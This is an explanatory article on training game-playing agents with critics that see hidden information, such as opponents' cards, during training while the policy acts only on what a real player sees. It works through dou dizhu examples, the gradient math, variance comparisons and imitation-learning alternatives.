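# Perfect-training-imperfect-execution: training game-playing agents on hidden information they cannot use in play

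## What does it mean to train on hidden information and play without it?

Perfect-training-imperfect-execution (PTIE) is a way of training programs to play games in which each player sees only part of the situation, as in most card games. The program learns by playing in a simulator, which has to track the full state of the game, including the other players' cards. During training, one component evaluates moves using all of this information, while another chooses moves using only what a real player would see. Only this second component is used in real games.

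Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) coined the name "perfect-training-imperfect-execution" in *PerfectDou*, which describes their program for the three-player card game dou dizhu, but the practice is older. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained robot controllers this way in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, and Yang and colleagues credit AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, with an earlier use in games.

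### One lead for six deals

In chess, both players see the whole board. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) counts a game as one of imperfect information if the players know different things or if two of them move at once. Card games meet the first condition, and the end of a game of dou dizhu is small enough to work through in full.

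One player, the landlord, plays against two peasants. Whoever leads puts down a single card, a pair or some larger combination. Each of the others in turn either passes or beats it with a higher combination, usually of the same kind. After two passes in a row, the last player to put down cards leads again. The first player to run out of cards wins, and if that player is a peasant, both peasants win.

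Suppose a peasant is about to lead and holds two fives and a queen, while the landlord and the other peasant hold two cards each. The leader has kept track of the cards played, and so knows that the four missing cards are two eights, a king and a three, but not who holds which. There are six possible deals.

| Landlord's cards | Partner's cards | Number of deals | Lead the fives | Lead the queen |
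|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | K, 3 | 1 | loses | wins |
| K, 3 | 8, 8 | 1 | wins | loses |
| K, 8 | 8, 3 | 2 | wins | loses |
| 8, 3 | K, 8 | 2 | wins | wins |

The fives lose only to a landlord with both eights, who puts them down and is out of cards. The queen loses to any landlord with the king, who takes the lead with it and goes out with the other card. In the top row the queen wins because the partner covers it with the king and then goes out with the three. (Leading a lone five never does better than the queen.)

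A player who could see the landlord's hand would win all six deals, but the real player has to pick one lead for all of them. If the deals are equally likely, leading the fives wins five times in six and leading the queen wins three times in six. In an actual game the deals would not be equally likely, because earlier plays give evidence about the landlord's hand. For example, a landlord who just passed on a pair of sevens probably does not have the eights.

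In game theory, an information set is the set of all positions that look the same to the player who must move. The six deals form one such set. A policy is the program's rule for choosing moves. It assigns a probability to every legal move at each information set. Because the player cannot distinguish the positions in a set, the probabilities must be the same in all of them.

Six deals can be listed, but real information sets are too large for that. An opponent in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, whereas dou dizhu allows more than 3 × 10²⁴ deals (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). The most successful poker methods need more computation as the hidden information grows, so they do not carry over to games like dou dizhu. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina,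 2026) puts the average information set in dou dizhu at 10²³ positions, and *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) puts the figure for mahjong above 10⁴⁸.

Games without cards can hide information too. In Generals.io, an online war game on a grid, players see only the cells they own, the ring of cells around those, and a scoreboard with everyone's total land and army. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows the same moment of a game in full and as each side sees it, with most of the board missing from the players' views.

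### Equilibrium and exploitability

A policy assigns probabilities to actions because opponents adapt. Somebody who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round once the other side notices. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. A best-responding opponent knows a policy, but not the hidden cards, and plays as well as possible against it. Exploitability is the amount this opponent could gain. It is zero at an equilibrium, so it measures how far a policy falls short of one. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program with zero exploitability at least ties on average against anybody if it plays each seat half the time. This guarantee does not hold with three players.

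Computing exploitability exactly requires covering the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games with millions of information sets, including versions of tic-tac-toe and hex in which players can't see their opponent's marks. Dou dizhu has at least 10⁵³ information sets, according to Fan and Farina, so researchers play programs against each other instead. These matches are weaker evidence because program A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A.

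### How an actor and a critic learn

Programs for these games mostly learn by self-play, playing with and against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues, one network controls both armies and learns from both sides' moves. Its only reward comes at the end of the game, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Such a sparse reward does not indicate which of the many moves mattered.

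Actor-critic methods deal with this by splitting the learner into an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a network that predicts the final result from the current position. Comparing what followed a move with the critic's prediction gives an estimate of the move's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average move in the same position.

Suppose that, in the card position, a half-trained policy leads the fives half the time and the queen the other half. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the policy's average result is 2/3. The advantage of the fives is 5/6 − 2/3, or +1/6, and the advantage of the queen is 1/2 − 2/3, or −1/6. Training should therefore shift probability towards the fives. In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the program has to estimate them from games. One round of training works as follows.

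1. The current policy plays a batch of games against copies of itself, and the simulator records every position, move and result.
2. The training program compares the critic's predictions with what happened next and computes an estimated advantage for each move.
3. It adjusts the policy so that moves with a positive advantage become more likely and moves with a negative one less likely.
4. It adjusts the critic so that the predictions fit the recorded results better. The new policy then plays a fresh batch.

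Most programs in this field use two standard tools for steps 2 and 3. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Once the probability of a move has shifted by a set fraction, such as a fifth, in the direction its advantage favours, shifting it further does not improve the training objective. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends estimates that rely on the critic's prediction one move later with estimates that look further ahead and rely more on actual results. The blend balances systematic error against random noise.

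None of this guarantees an equilibrium. Self-play under imperfect information tends to cycle, as when a rock player gives way to a paper player and then to a scissors player. The usual remedy is to reward the policy for staying somewhat random and to keep the updates small. With that remedy and careful tuning, PPO and two close relatives did at least as well as the more specialised methods that Rudolph and colleagues tested over 7,000 training runs. Most of the field did not expect this result, because the specialised methods were designed for such games.

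### What the simulator knows

The critic appears only in steps 2 and 4 and isn't needed in games against real opponents. *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019), a robotics paper, points out that developers can discard the critic once the policy has finished training. The critic's inputs therefore don't have to be available in play. During training, the simulator deals the cards, so it has a record of all of them and can pass them to the critic with almost no extra effort.

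A full-information critic receives the hidden information as well as the player's own view, while an own-information critic receives only the player's view. In PerfectDou, the policy's inputs include the player's own hand, the unplayed cards as a single pool, and the last fifteen moves. The critic receives all of that plus the other players' hands. In the endgame above, this extra input would identify which row of the table applies.

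Seeing the hidden cards might help the critic separate some of the luck of the deal from the quality of the play. An own-information critic has to predict two thirds for all six deals, while a full-information critic can learn that the two deals in the bottom row are already won whichever lead the peasant chooses, so a win there earns neither lead any credit. The policy never receives the hidden cards. They affect it only through the updates in step 3, so the trained player still has to infer what it can from the cards on the table.

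This method depends on having an actor separate from the network that judges moves. DouZero, the strongest dou dizhu program before PerfectDou, has no separate actor. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best one. Yang and colleagues observe that including hidden cards in its input would be cheating, because the same network judges the moves and plays the game.

### Four uses of hidden information in training

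The core of PTIE is giving the critic hidden information as input, but hidden information can enter training in other ways, and a program may combine several of them. Distinguishing these methods matters because a good result for one is not evidence that the others work.

The critic can use only part of the hidden information. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that it can receive any signal that depends on the true state, such as the hand of one of two opponents, alongside the player's own history without biasing the policy's updates on average. They also propose statistical tests for which signals are worth adding.

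The reward can also depend on hidden cards. For most of its training, PerfectDou received a bonus on top of the game score. The bonus depended on the other players' hands, and its calculation used a routine that finds the fewest plays needed to empty a hand. Yang and colleagues count this as part of PTIE too. Changing the reward is more intrusive than changing the critic's input because it can change what the policy learns to pursue, and Yang and colleagues dropped the bonus for the last stage of training. Li and colleagues were considering a similar method for mahjong, which would compare all players' starting hands and give less reward for a round that good luck had made easy.

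A third possibility is to let the policy itself have the hidden information for a while. Suphx, the mahjong program that Li and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, went through a stage as a full-information player, with the other players' tiles and the undrawn tiles among its inputs. The developers then blanked out a growing share of those inputs until none remained. For Yang and colleagues this is a neighbour of PTIE and not an instance of it, since in their method the actor never depends on the hidden cards and so has nothing to unlearn. Li and colleagues had in fact suggested an "oracle critic" as future work in 2020. (Training an ordinary player to copy the moves of a full-information player is a different technique again.)

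Finally, the hidden facts can serve as a target to predict. A network receives only what the player sees and learns to predict the rest, using correct answers from the simulator. *DouZero+* (2022) describes a network that estimates how many cards of each rank the next player holds and passes the estimate to the network that chooses the move. For the German card game skat, *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) describes a network that assigns each of the 32 cards to one of the three hands or to the two cards set aside. The network learned more easily when it predicted all 32 cards, including those whose place the player already knew. Sokota and colleagues use their predictor to generate plausible versions of the hidden information during play, and their program tries out its candidate moves in each. Pinto and colleagues trained one of the actor's inner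 layers to predict the full state. All of these methods give the program an explicit estimate of the hidden facts during real play, which a discarded critic does not, though the estimate can be wrong.

### What the method requires

All of these uses need a source that exposes the hidden information. Card games meet this requirement easily, because any program that can deal and score a hand already stores every card. Video games and war games require building a simulator that matches the real rules. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 ranked games from the live server and comparing every cell on every turn.

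The full state is harder to obtain in physical tasks. Pinto and colleagues could give their critic the exact positions of the robot and the block because both existed in a physics simulator. They had to vary textures, lighting and camera angles at random during training so that the policy would work with images from a real camera. Ebi and colleagues note that access to the full state is often unrealistic, which is part of their case for critics that use less information.

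A log can replace the simulator if it records the hidden information along with the moves. Old logs of this kind from other people's games are enough to train a predictor of hidden cards, but they are much less useful for PPO, which updates the policy from games that the current policy, or one very close to it, has just played. A program that learns by playing strangers on someone else's server that hides the other hands could train a full-information critic only if the server released the complete deal afterwards.

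## How does a critic that sees hidden cards train a policy that does not?

A simulator that stores every card makes a full-information critic possible. The critic's predictions are useful even though the policy must treat all the deals in an information set alike, because on average, training moves the policy only by a weighted average over those deals. Averaging the critic's predictions in this way gives the same number that a perfect own-information critic would predict.

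### The gradient

Let J be the policy's expected final score. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J would change if training nudged each of the adjustable numbers inside the policy network, so a small step along the gradient improves the policy. For PerfectDou, Yang and colleagues write it as

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a | h) · Q(D(h), a) ]

Here h is a position, a is the player's move there, and π(a | h) is the probability the policy gives that move. This probability is the same for every position in an information set. D(h) is h with all the hidden cards face up, and Q(D(h), a) is the expected final score after move a in that position. E is the average over the positions and moves that come up when the current policies play.

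The factor ∇log π(a | h) is the direction in which to change the network to make move a more likely. Moves that the policy makes often also appear often in the data, and the logarithm corrects for this because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. Multiplying by Q makes the change larger for moves that lead to higher scores.

The ordinary gradient replaces Q(D(h), a) with Q(I, a), the expected score after move a when the player knows only the information set I. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* that the ordinary gradient remains valid with several players and hidden information. We still need to check that using Q(D(h), a) instead of Q(I, a) leaves the gradient unchanged.

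### Why the hidden cards average out

The training games in which the player makes move a at information set I differ only in the hidden cards and in what happens afterwards.

1. The factor ∇log π(a | I) is the same in all of these games, because the policy network received the same input. It can therefore come outside the average, which leaves the average of Q(D(h), a) over the deals.
2. Each deal counts in proportion to how often it occurs among these games. The player could not see the hidden cards, so the choice of a carries no information about them, and the proportions are simply P(h | I), the probability of each deal given what the player knows.
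3. The expected score in each deal, averaged over the deals with these weights, is the expected score given I. That is the definition of Q(I, a).

In symbols, the contribution of move a at information set I is

Σₕ P(h | I) · ∇log π(a | I) · Q(D(h), a) = ∇log π(a | I) · Σₕ P(h | I) · Q(D(h), a) = ∇log π(a | I) · Q(I, a)

and adding up over all information sets and moves gives the ordinary gradient.

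The second step would fail if the actor could see the hidden cards. In the dou dizhu endgame, it would then lead the queen only when the landlord did not hold the king. The games with a queen lead would include only favorable deals, so the queen would look better than it is. When the actor cannot see the hidden cards, all six deals occur equally often after either lead. For the fives, the full-information value is 0 in one deal and 1 in the other five, which averages to the own-information value of 5/6.

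The weights P(h | I) need not be equal. Srinivasan and colleagues show that they depend on chance and on how the other players have acted. The probabilities of the player's own earlier moves cancel out because they are the same for every deal in the set. Nobody has to calculate the weights, because self-play produces the deals in the right proportions.

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves the result for a single decision-maker. It carries over to games because opponents whose policies are fixed during an update are part of the environment. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves versions for teams and describes the two kinds of critic as differing in when the hidden information is averaged over. An own-information critic averages over it while learning its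 values, and a full-information critic leaves the averaging to the policy update. Yang and colleagues make the same point when they write that training "implicitly gives an expected value estimation on each infoset".

The critic must receive what the player has seen as well as the hidden cards, because the player's later moves depend on what it remembers. PerfectDou's critic receives both. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that a critic that receives only the true state, as in the original robotics work of Pinto and colleagues, is generally biased. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the true state plus the policy's internal memory is enough, even if that memory has lost some of the past. The critic then doesn't need a second network trained to process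 the raw history.

### What the critic predicts

The derivation also depends on the definition of Q, the critic's target. Yang and colleagues define it as the expected score when the current policy keeps choosing the moves. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) defines it the same way, as the expected score from starting in the true state with the player's memory, making the move, and then following the partially informed policy. The critic therefore predicts how well a player who cannot see the hidden cards will do on a given deal, not what a player who sees them could achieve. The PerfectDou abstract makes this distinction a little less clear by describing training "as if it is a perfect information game".

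A small game shows why the difference matters. The opponent holds one hidden card, which is Low with probability 0.6 and High with probability 0.4. The player can go bold, which scores +1 against Low and −1 against High, or play safe, which scores 0.1 either way. Bold is the better choice because it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.

With a third move, "wait", the player can put off the choice between bold and safe for a moment without penalty, but the card stays face down. A player who could see the card would go bold against Low and play safe against High, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. A critic that predicted the results of such play would value waiting at 0.64 and going bold at 0.2. The policy would therefore learn to wait, even though waiting would not help it choose, because it still could not see the card.

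A full-information critic like PTIE's predicts the results of the actual policy. If that policy goes bold half the time after waiting, waiting is worth 0.55 when the card is Low (the average of 1 and 0.1) and −0.45 when it is High (the average of −1 and 0.1). Across both cards, waiting is worth 0.15, less than going bold straight away. If the policy later learns always to go bold, the value of waiting rises to 0.2, its maximum. The critic therefore has to keep learning as the policy changes.

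### One round of training

Training repeats the same round many thousands of times. In the earlier dou dizhu endgame, the half-trained policy picks each lead half the time, and a win scores 1.

A round begins with a batch of self-play games, 2,048 in Fan and Farina's dou dizhu experiments. For every move, the training program stores both the player's own view and the full position. PerfectDou has separate policies for the landlord and the two peasants, and each learns only from its own moves, playing against the latest versions of the other two. Suppose one game reaches an endgame in which the landlord holds a king and an eight. A peasant's policy happens to lead the queen, and the peasants lose.

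The program trains the critic by regression on full positions, adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the results. In this deal, leading the fives wins and leading the queen loses, so the prediction settles at 1/2. When the landlord holds an eight and a three, both leads win, and the prediction settles at 1.

In its simplest form, the advantage estimate is the result minus the critic's prediction. For the lost game, this is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. If the landlord had held the eight and the three, it would have been 1 − 1 = 0. An own-information critic predicts 2/3 in both games, so its estimates would have been −2/3 and +1/3. Over the six deals, the full-information advantage of the queen is +1/2 once, −1/2 three times and 0 twice, which averages to −1/6, the same as the own-information advantage.

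This calculation uses a sampled result and a baseline (the prediction subtracted from it) where the formula has Q(D(h), a). PerfectDou's training uses the same form. It may look suspicious that the baseline depends on cards the policy cannot see, but it leaves the gradient unchanged on average. Fan and Farina's proof holds the full position fixed. The baseline is then a constant b, and its average contribution to the gradient is

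b · Σₐ π(a | I) · ∇log π(a | I) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | I) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of the moves always add up to 1. This is true of any baseline, so even a badly trained critic does no systematic harm in this role. It can do some harm when generalised advantage estimation relies on its later predictions. PerfectDou sets the blend to 0.95, where 1 would mean relying on actual results alone. It also computes advantages over stretches of 24 moves, so in a longer game a prediction has to stand in for the rest.

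To update the policy, the program feeds the stored own-view inputs to the policy network and changes the probability of each move according to that move's advantage, within the limits set by proximal policy optimisation. The hidden cards in the lost game affect the policy only through the number −1/2. This makes the queen a little less likely in all six deals, including the one where it is the only winning lead. Other games in the batch make the queen more likely, and the net change depends on the sum over all the games.

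The order of the steps can vary. Fan and Farina update the policies using the current critic and then retrain the critic, making four passes over the batch each time. They also train the critic on games from the past 64 rounds, while the policies learn only from new games. Their dou dizhu program trained for 40,000 rounds in about 55 hours on four graphics cards, after which it no longer needed the critic.

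### The noise in a single game

By the argument so far, the two kinds of critic give the same gradient on average. But a program uses a finite batch of games, so it also matters how widely the estimates from single games scatter around that average. The bold/safe game without the option to wait is small enough that we can compute this scatter exactly.

Let p be the probability of going bold, and let the policy's only adjustable number be the log-odds θ = log(p / (1 − p)). The expected score is J = 0.2p + 0.1(1 − p). Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient is

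dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025

for a policy that starts at 50/50. It is positive, so training should shift the policy towards bold. The factor ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 after a bold move and −p = −0.5 after a safe one. A single-game estimate of the gradient is this factor times an advantage.

To get the advantage, a program can subtract an own-information baseline from the sampled reward. This baseline is always 0.15, the average score of the 50/50 policy. The program can instead subtract a full-information baseline, which is 0.55 when the card is Low and −0.45 when it is High. A third option is to ignore the sampled reward and use the exact own-information action values, 0.2 for bold and 0.1 for safe, minus their average of 0.15. The table shows the gradient estimate from each method in each possible game.

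| Card and move | Probability | Reward minus own-information baseline | Reward minus full-information baseline | Exact own-information values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, bold | 0.3 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.425 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.225 | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.025 |
| Low, safe | 0.3 | −0.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = 0.025 | −0.5 × (0.1 − 0.55) = 0.225 | −0.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = 0.025 |
| High, bold | 0.2 | 0.5 × (−1 − 0.15) = −0.575 | 0.5 × (−1 + 0.45) = −0.275 | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.025 |
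| High, safe | 0.2 | −0.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = 0.025 | −0.5 × (0.1 + 0.45) = −0.275 | −0.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = 0.025 |
| Mean | | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Variance | | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |

All three methods have the correct mean. The variance is the average squared estimate minus the square of the mean:

- Own-information baseline: 0.3 × 0.425² + 0.2 × 0.575² + 0.5 × 0.025² − 0.025² = 0.12
- Full-information baseline: 0.6 × 0.225² + 0.4 × 0.275² − 0.025² = 0.06
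- Exact own-information values: 0.025² − 0.025² = 0

Halving the variance halves the number of games needed. To reach a standard error of 0.0125, half the size of the gradient, a program needs 0.12 / 0.0125² = 768 games with the own-information baseline and 384 with the full-information one.

The full-information baseline removes the luck of the deal, the part of the reward that comes from a good or bad card whatever the player does. Another kind of noise remains because the better move depends on the card. Every Low card pushes the policy towards bold and every High card pushes it towards safe. The policy cannot follow both, and the correct update is the small difference between the two pushes. Exact own-information values already include this difference, so every game gives the same estimate.

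Poker experiments also show that a baseline with access to the hidden cards can cut the noise. Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, note that the expected result of a poker hand heavily favours the player with the better cards. They tested baselines in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, using a training method that differs from actor-critic but also learns from sampled games. When they sampled moves uniformly, exploitability fell only modestly faster with a learned baseline for each information set than with no baseline. A learned baseline for each full position, including the hidden cards, did significantly better.

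### Why the quietest critic is hard to get

Hidden cards can still help even though exact own-information values have no variance, because those values have to be learned, and the noise returns at that stage. Bold scores +1 or −1 with an average of 0.2, so its variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Estimating its value with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to the 0.0125 above, takes 0.96 / 0.05² = 384 bold games. A 50/50 policy needs 768 games to produce them, the same number as with the own-information baseline.

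A full-information critic needs fewer games here. The payoff is fixed once the card and the move are known, so one game of each combination is enough to learn all four values. After that, the policy can learn from every game, even one in which it played safe, because the critic can supply what bold would have earned against the same card. An own-information critic can make up some of the difference by spreading its learning over many rounds. In this game the value of bold never changes, so 768 games in total would be enough, but in a real game the values drift as the policies change.

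Lyu and colleagues found the same trade-off in their Morning Game. Two players each choose part of a breakfast without seeing the other's choice. Cereal with milk scores 3, pickles with vodka scores 1, and the other combinations score 0. If both choose at random, an own-information critic should value cereal at 1.5, while a critic that also receives the other player's choice should value it at 3 if that choice is milk and 0 if it is vodka. In their experiments, both critics converged to the right values, but the values the better-informed critic gave cereal kept varying with the other player's choice, however long training went on. They prove more generally that replacing exact own-information action values with those of a fully trained critic that has extra information never lowers the variance. They also acknowledge that the better-informed critic's values are easier to learn.

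Baisero and Amato go further and argue that the true state has no value as information. The gradient formula uses own-information values, they write, and "there is no such thing" as values more informative than those. They think the true state helps because it is a useful input for a neural network, which would otherwise have to infer the likely states from the history alone. In theory, they add, a state drawn at random from the ones the player considers possible would work just as well.

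This is right for the formula with exact action values, but not for a sampled reward minus a baseline. In the bold/safe game, if the program draws a fresh card from the same 60/40 odds and uses the baseline for that card, the variance rises to 0.18, higher than if it ignored the card. The real card reduces the noise because it also determined the real reward. PerfectDou subtracts its critic's predictions from sampled results, so it can benefit from the critic in both ways.

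The difficulty of learning own-information values depends on the learner. Davis and colleagues stored their baselines in tables, where a single entry for an information set covers many deals and so collects samples quickly. This is why their information-set baseline did relatively well early in training in a version of Leduc hold'em in which one player hands the other 100 chips after every game. A neural network in a game with 10²³ deals per information set has to infer the likely deals from a summary of the past instead. Lambrechts and colleagues trace part of the error to aliasing, in which that summary merges situations that call for different beliefs.

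Even a perfect full-information critic leaves one more source of noise, because good players of these games act partly at random. Fan and Farina give the example of matching pennies, in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails and the first player wins if the choices match. If the second player chooses each side half the time, the expected result is 0 whatever the first player chooses, so both of the first player's choices have an advantage of 0. But the actual result is always +1 or −1, so an advantage estimate that relies on it mistakes the effect of the second player's random choice for an effect of the first player's. To reduce this noise, Fan and Farina use a full-information critic that predicts a separate value for each move. At every later position, the program averages these values over all the moves the policy might have made, so the estimate depends much less on which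 move it sampled.

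## Why not train a player that sees everything and copy it?

A full-information critic gives the policy one noisy number per move. To give it much more information, developers could turn all the cards face up and train a full-information player as a teacher. This is usually quicker than training an ordinary player because the teacher never has to guess. The developers could then train an ordinary policy, the student, to predict the teacher's move at every position. The student would get an answer for each move without waiting for the result of the game. Robotics researchers often train controllers this way. In a game with hidden cards, though, the teacher's best move may depend on cards that the student cannot see.

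### What a copy learns

Adding one move to the bold/safe game shows what goes wrong. As before, bold scores +1 against a Low card (probability 0.6) and −1 against a High one, while safe always scores 0.1. The new move, "peek", subtracts 0.05 from the score and turns the card face up before the player chooses between bold and safe.

The full-information player still earns 0.64. It never peeks, because it would lose 0.05 to see a card it can already see. A player who cannot see the card should peek first, then go bold against Low and safe against High, which earns 0.64 − 0.05 = 0.59. Without peeking, this player's best option is to always go bold, which earns 0.20.

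Imitation training usually minimises the average of −log π(a | I), where a is the teacher's move and π(a | I) is the probability the copy gives that move. If the copy goes bold with probability p, this average is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. The copy therefore goes bold 60% of the time whatever the card is, and earns 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Always playing the copy's most likely move would raise this to 0.20, but the copy would still never peek, because the teacher never did.

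Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. The best copy gives each move the teacher's average probability over all the positions that the student cannot tell apart:

π_copy(a | I) = Σₕ P(h | I) · π_teacher(a | D(h))

They call the mismatch between the teacher and its copy the imitation gap. PTIE averages the scores of the moves over the same deals, whereas the copy averages the teacher's moves. The difference matters even when the player has no way to peek at hidden information. In the dou dizhu endgame, a teacher that tosses a coin whenever both leads win would lead the fives two thirds of the time. Its copy would win 2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 13/18 of its games, whereas always leading the fives wins 15/18.

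### How a critic comes to credit a peek

PTIE's critic predicts the score of the policy that cannot see the card. After a peek, the card is part of the player's own view, so the policy can learn a different move for each card. Suppose that after peeking it picks the better move with probability c. Averaged over the two cards, the value of peeking is then

0.6 × (c + 0.1(1 − c)) + 0.4 × (0.1c − (1 − c)) − 0.05 = 0.98c − 0.39

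An untrained policy has c = 0.5, which makes peeking worth 0.10, half as much as going bold. Early updates may therefore make the policy slightly less likely to peek. But every game with a peek also trains the policy to use the card, since bold has an advantage of +0.45 when the card is Low and safe has an advantage of +0.55 when it is High. Once c passes about 0.60, peeking is worth more than going bold, and its value rises to 0.59 as c approaches 1.

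This works only if the policy keeps trying the peek for long enough, because the critic cannot correct a policy that has stopped exploring. That is one reason to reward the policy for staying somewhat random.

Robots face the same problem when they must move a camera to see what to do. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains this behaviour with a critic that has the true state or extra sensors and a policy that has neither. The training still copies recorded moves, but it weights each by its advantage, so it does not depend on a teacher that already sees everything and has no reason to look.

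### The gap in experiments

Weihs and colleagues tested copying in a game they call Poisoned Doors. One door is worth 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the player has to find by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, which changes from game to game, is worth 2, and the rest are worth −2. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and opens it. The copy picks an unlocked door at random, which averages −2/3 with four doors in all.

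After about 300,000 training steps, copying scored −0.59. PPO without a teacher scored 0, the reward for never opening a door. The usual compromises, copying first and then switching to reinforcement learning or running both with fixed weights, scored −0.17. Starting with imitation is a handicap here because the policy first has to unlearn opening unlocked doors.

The same problem can arise when the teacher sees only slightly more than the student. In a grid world where the player searches for a goal in one of the corners, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see and trained 25 students for each pairing. Students did almost as well as possible when the teacher's view matched their own, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther.

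*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) uses two other grid worlds. The reward is −2 for each step, +20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, a patch of weak ice lies somewhere in the middle, and the student's image of the lake does not show it. The safe route goes around the lake. In Tiger Door, the student can make a detour to press a button that reveals where it is safe to go.

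| Task | Full-information player | Its copy | Best possible for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The copies walked straight across the ice and straight to one of the doors. Reinforcement learning did not solve these tasks either. Within the same training budget, it failed to find a good policy both with an ordinary critic and with one that had hidden information. (The informed critic, as Warrington and colleagues define it, receives only the true state and not the player's own view, so it is the kind that can bias the policy.)

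Copying has an advantage in speed. Pinto and colleagues compared their full-information critic with DAgger, a method in which the student plays and the teacher labels the positions the student reaches. In every environment they tried, the copies improved much faster at first but then levelled off below the policies trained with the critic. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that copying converged faster than reinforcement learning without access to the hidden information in controlled comparisons on simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Copying also seemed to do better on the tasks that reinforcement learning was slow to learn. Presumably the student's own sensors let it work out most of what the teacher knew in those tasks.

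### Repairing the copy

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, decides position by position how much to copy. It adds a second actor that has the student's view and learns only to imitate the teacher. If this actor can reproduce the teacher's move, copying is probably safe. The weight on the imitation loss is

w = exp(−αd)

where d measures the mismatch between the teacher's move probabilities and the second actor's, and α sets how strict the test is. Reinforcement learning gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. In the peek game the second actor settles at 60/40, so d is −log 0.6 = 0.51 for a Low card and −log 0.4 = 0.92 for a High one. With α = 5, the weights on copying are 0.08 and 0.01. Reinforcement learning does nearly all the work and can find the peek.

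ADVISOR scored 1 on Poisoned Doors, the best possible result without knowing the good door. The gains on standard navigation tasks in simulated homes were smaller. When the player had to reach a given location, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for copying. When the player had to find a type of object, ADVISOR succeeded 22.7% of the time after a tenth of the training, against 11.1% for reinforcement learning. By the end of training, reinforcement learning was ahead, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

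*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) points to a case in which ADVISOR's test gives the wrong answer. We can reproduce it by splitting the peek game into two steps, so that the player first decides whether to peek or carry on, and then chooses between bold and safe. The teacher carries on whatever the card is, so the second actor copies this first step perfectly. The mismatch is therefore 0 and the weight on copying is 1, which means ADVISOR switches off reinforcement learning at the one step where the student needs it. Reweighting the teacher's moves can't help because the teacher never peeks, so the signal to peek has to come from somewhere else.

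Warrington and colleagues change the teacher instead. In their method, A2D, the student plays, and the training program uses the results to adjust the teacher so that a student copying it would score higher. The student then copies the new teacher, and the cycle repeats. In the peek game, the teacher would have to learn to peek at a card it can already see, and the student could then copy it exactly.

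Warrington and colleagues prove that copying reaches the best possible policy if the mismatch is zero for every optimal teacher, and they note that even a small mismatch can reduce the student's reward by an arbitrarily large amount. Over 20 runs of each grid world, A2D reliably found the best policy in about as many steps as it took to train a full-information player alone. But A2D needs a teacher that developers can retrain, and the teachers in Weihs and colleagues' navigation tasks were fixed. A2D also differs greatly from simple copying, because the rewards in the student's own games drive the learning, as they do in PTIE.

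### The same gap in language models

Much of the work on privileged teachers in 2026 concerns language models. In self-distillation, a model that has the reference solution in its prompt teaches a copy of itself that has only the question. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on partial answers that had led the student to fail. The teacher recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. With an unrelated reference solution, the teacher's rate fell to 32%, so its advantage came from the content of the solution. The student can at best match the teacher's average over all the solutions the teacher might have been given, which may just make the student less certain.

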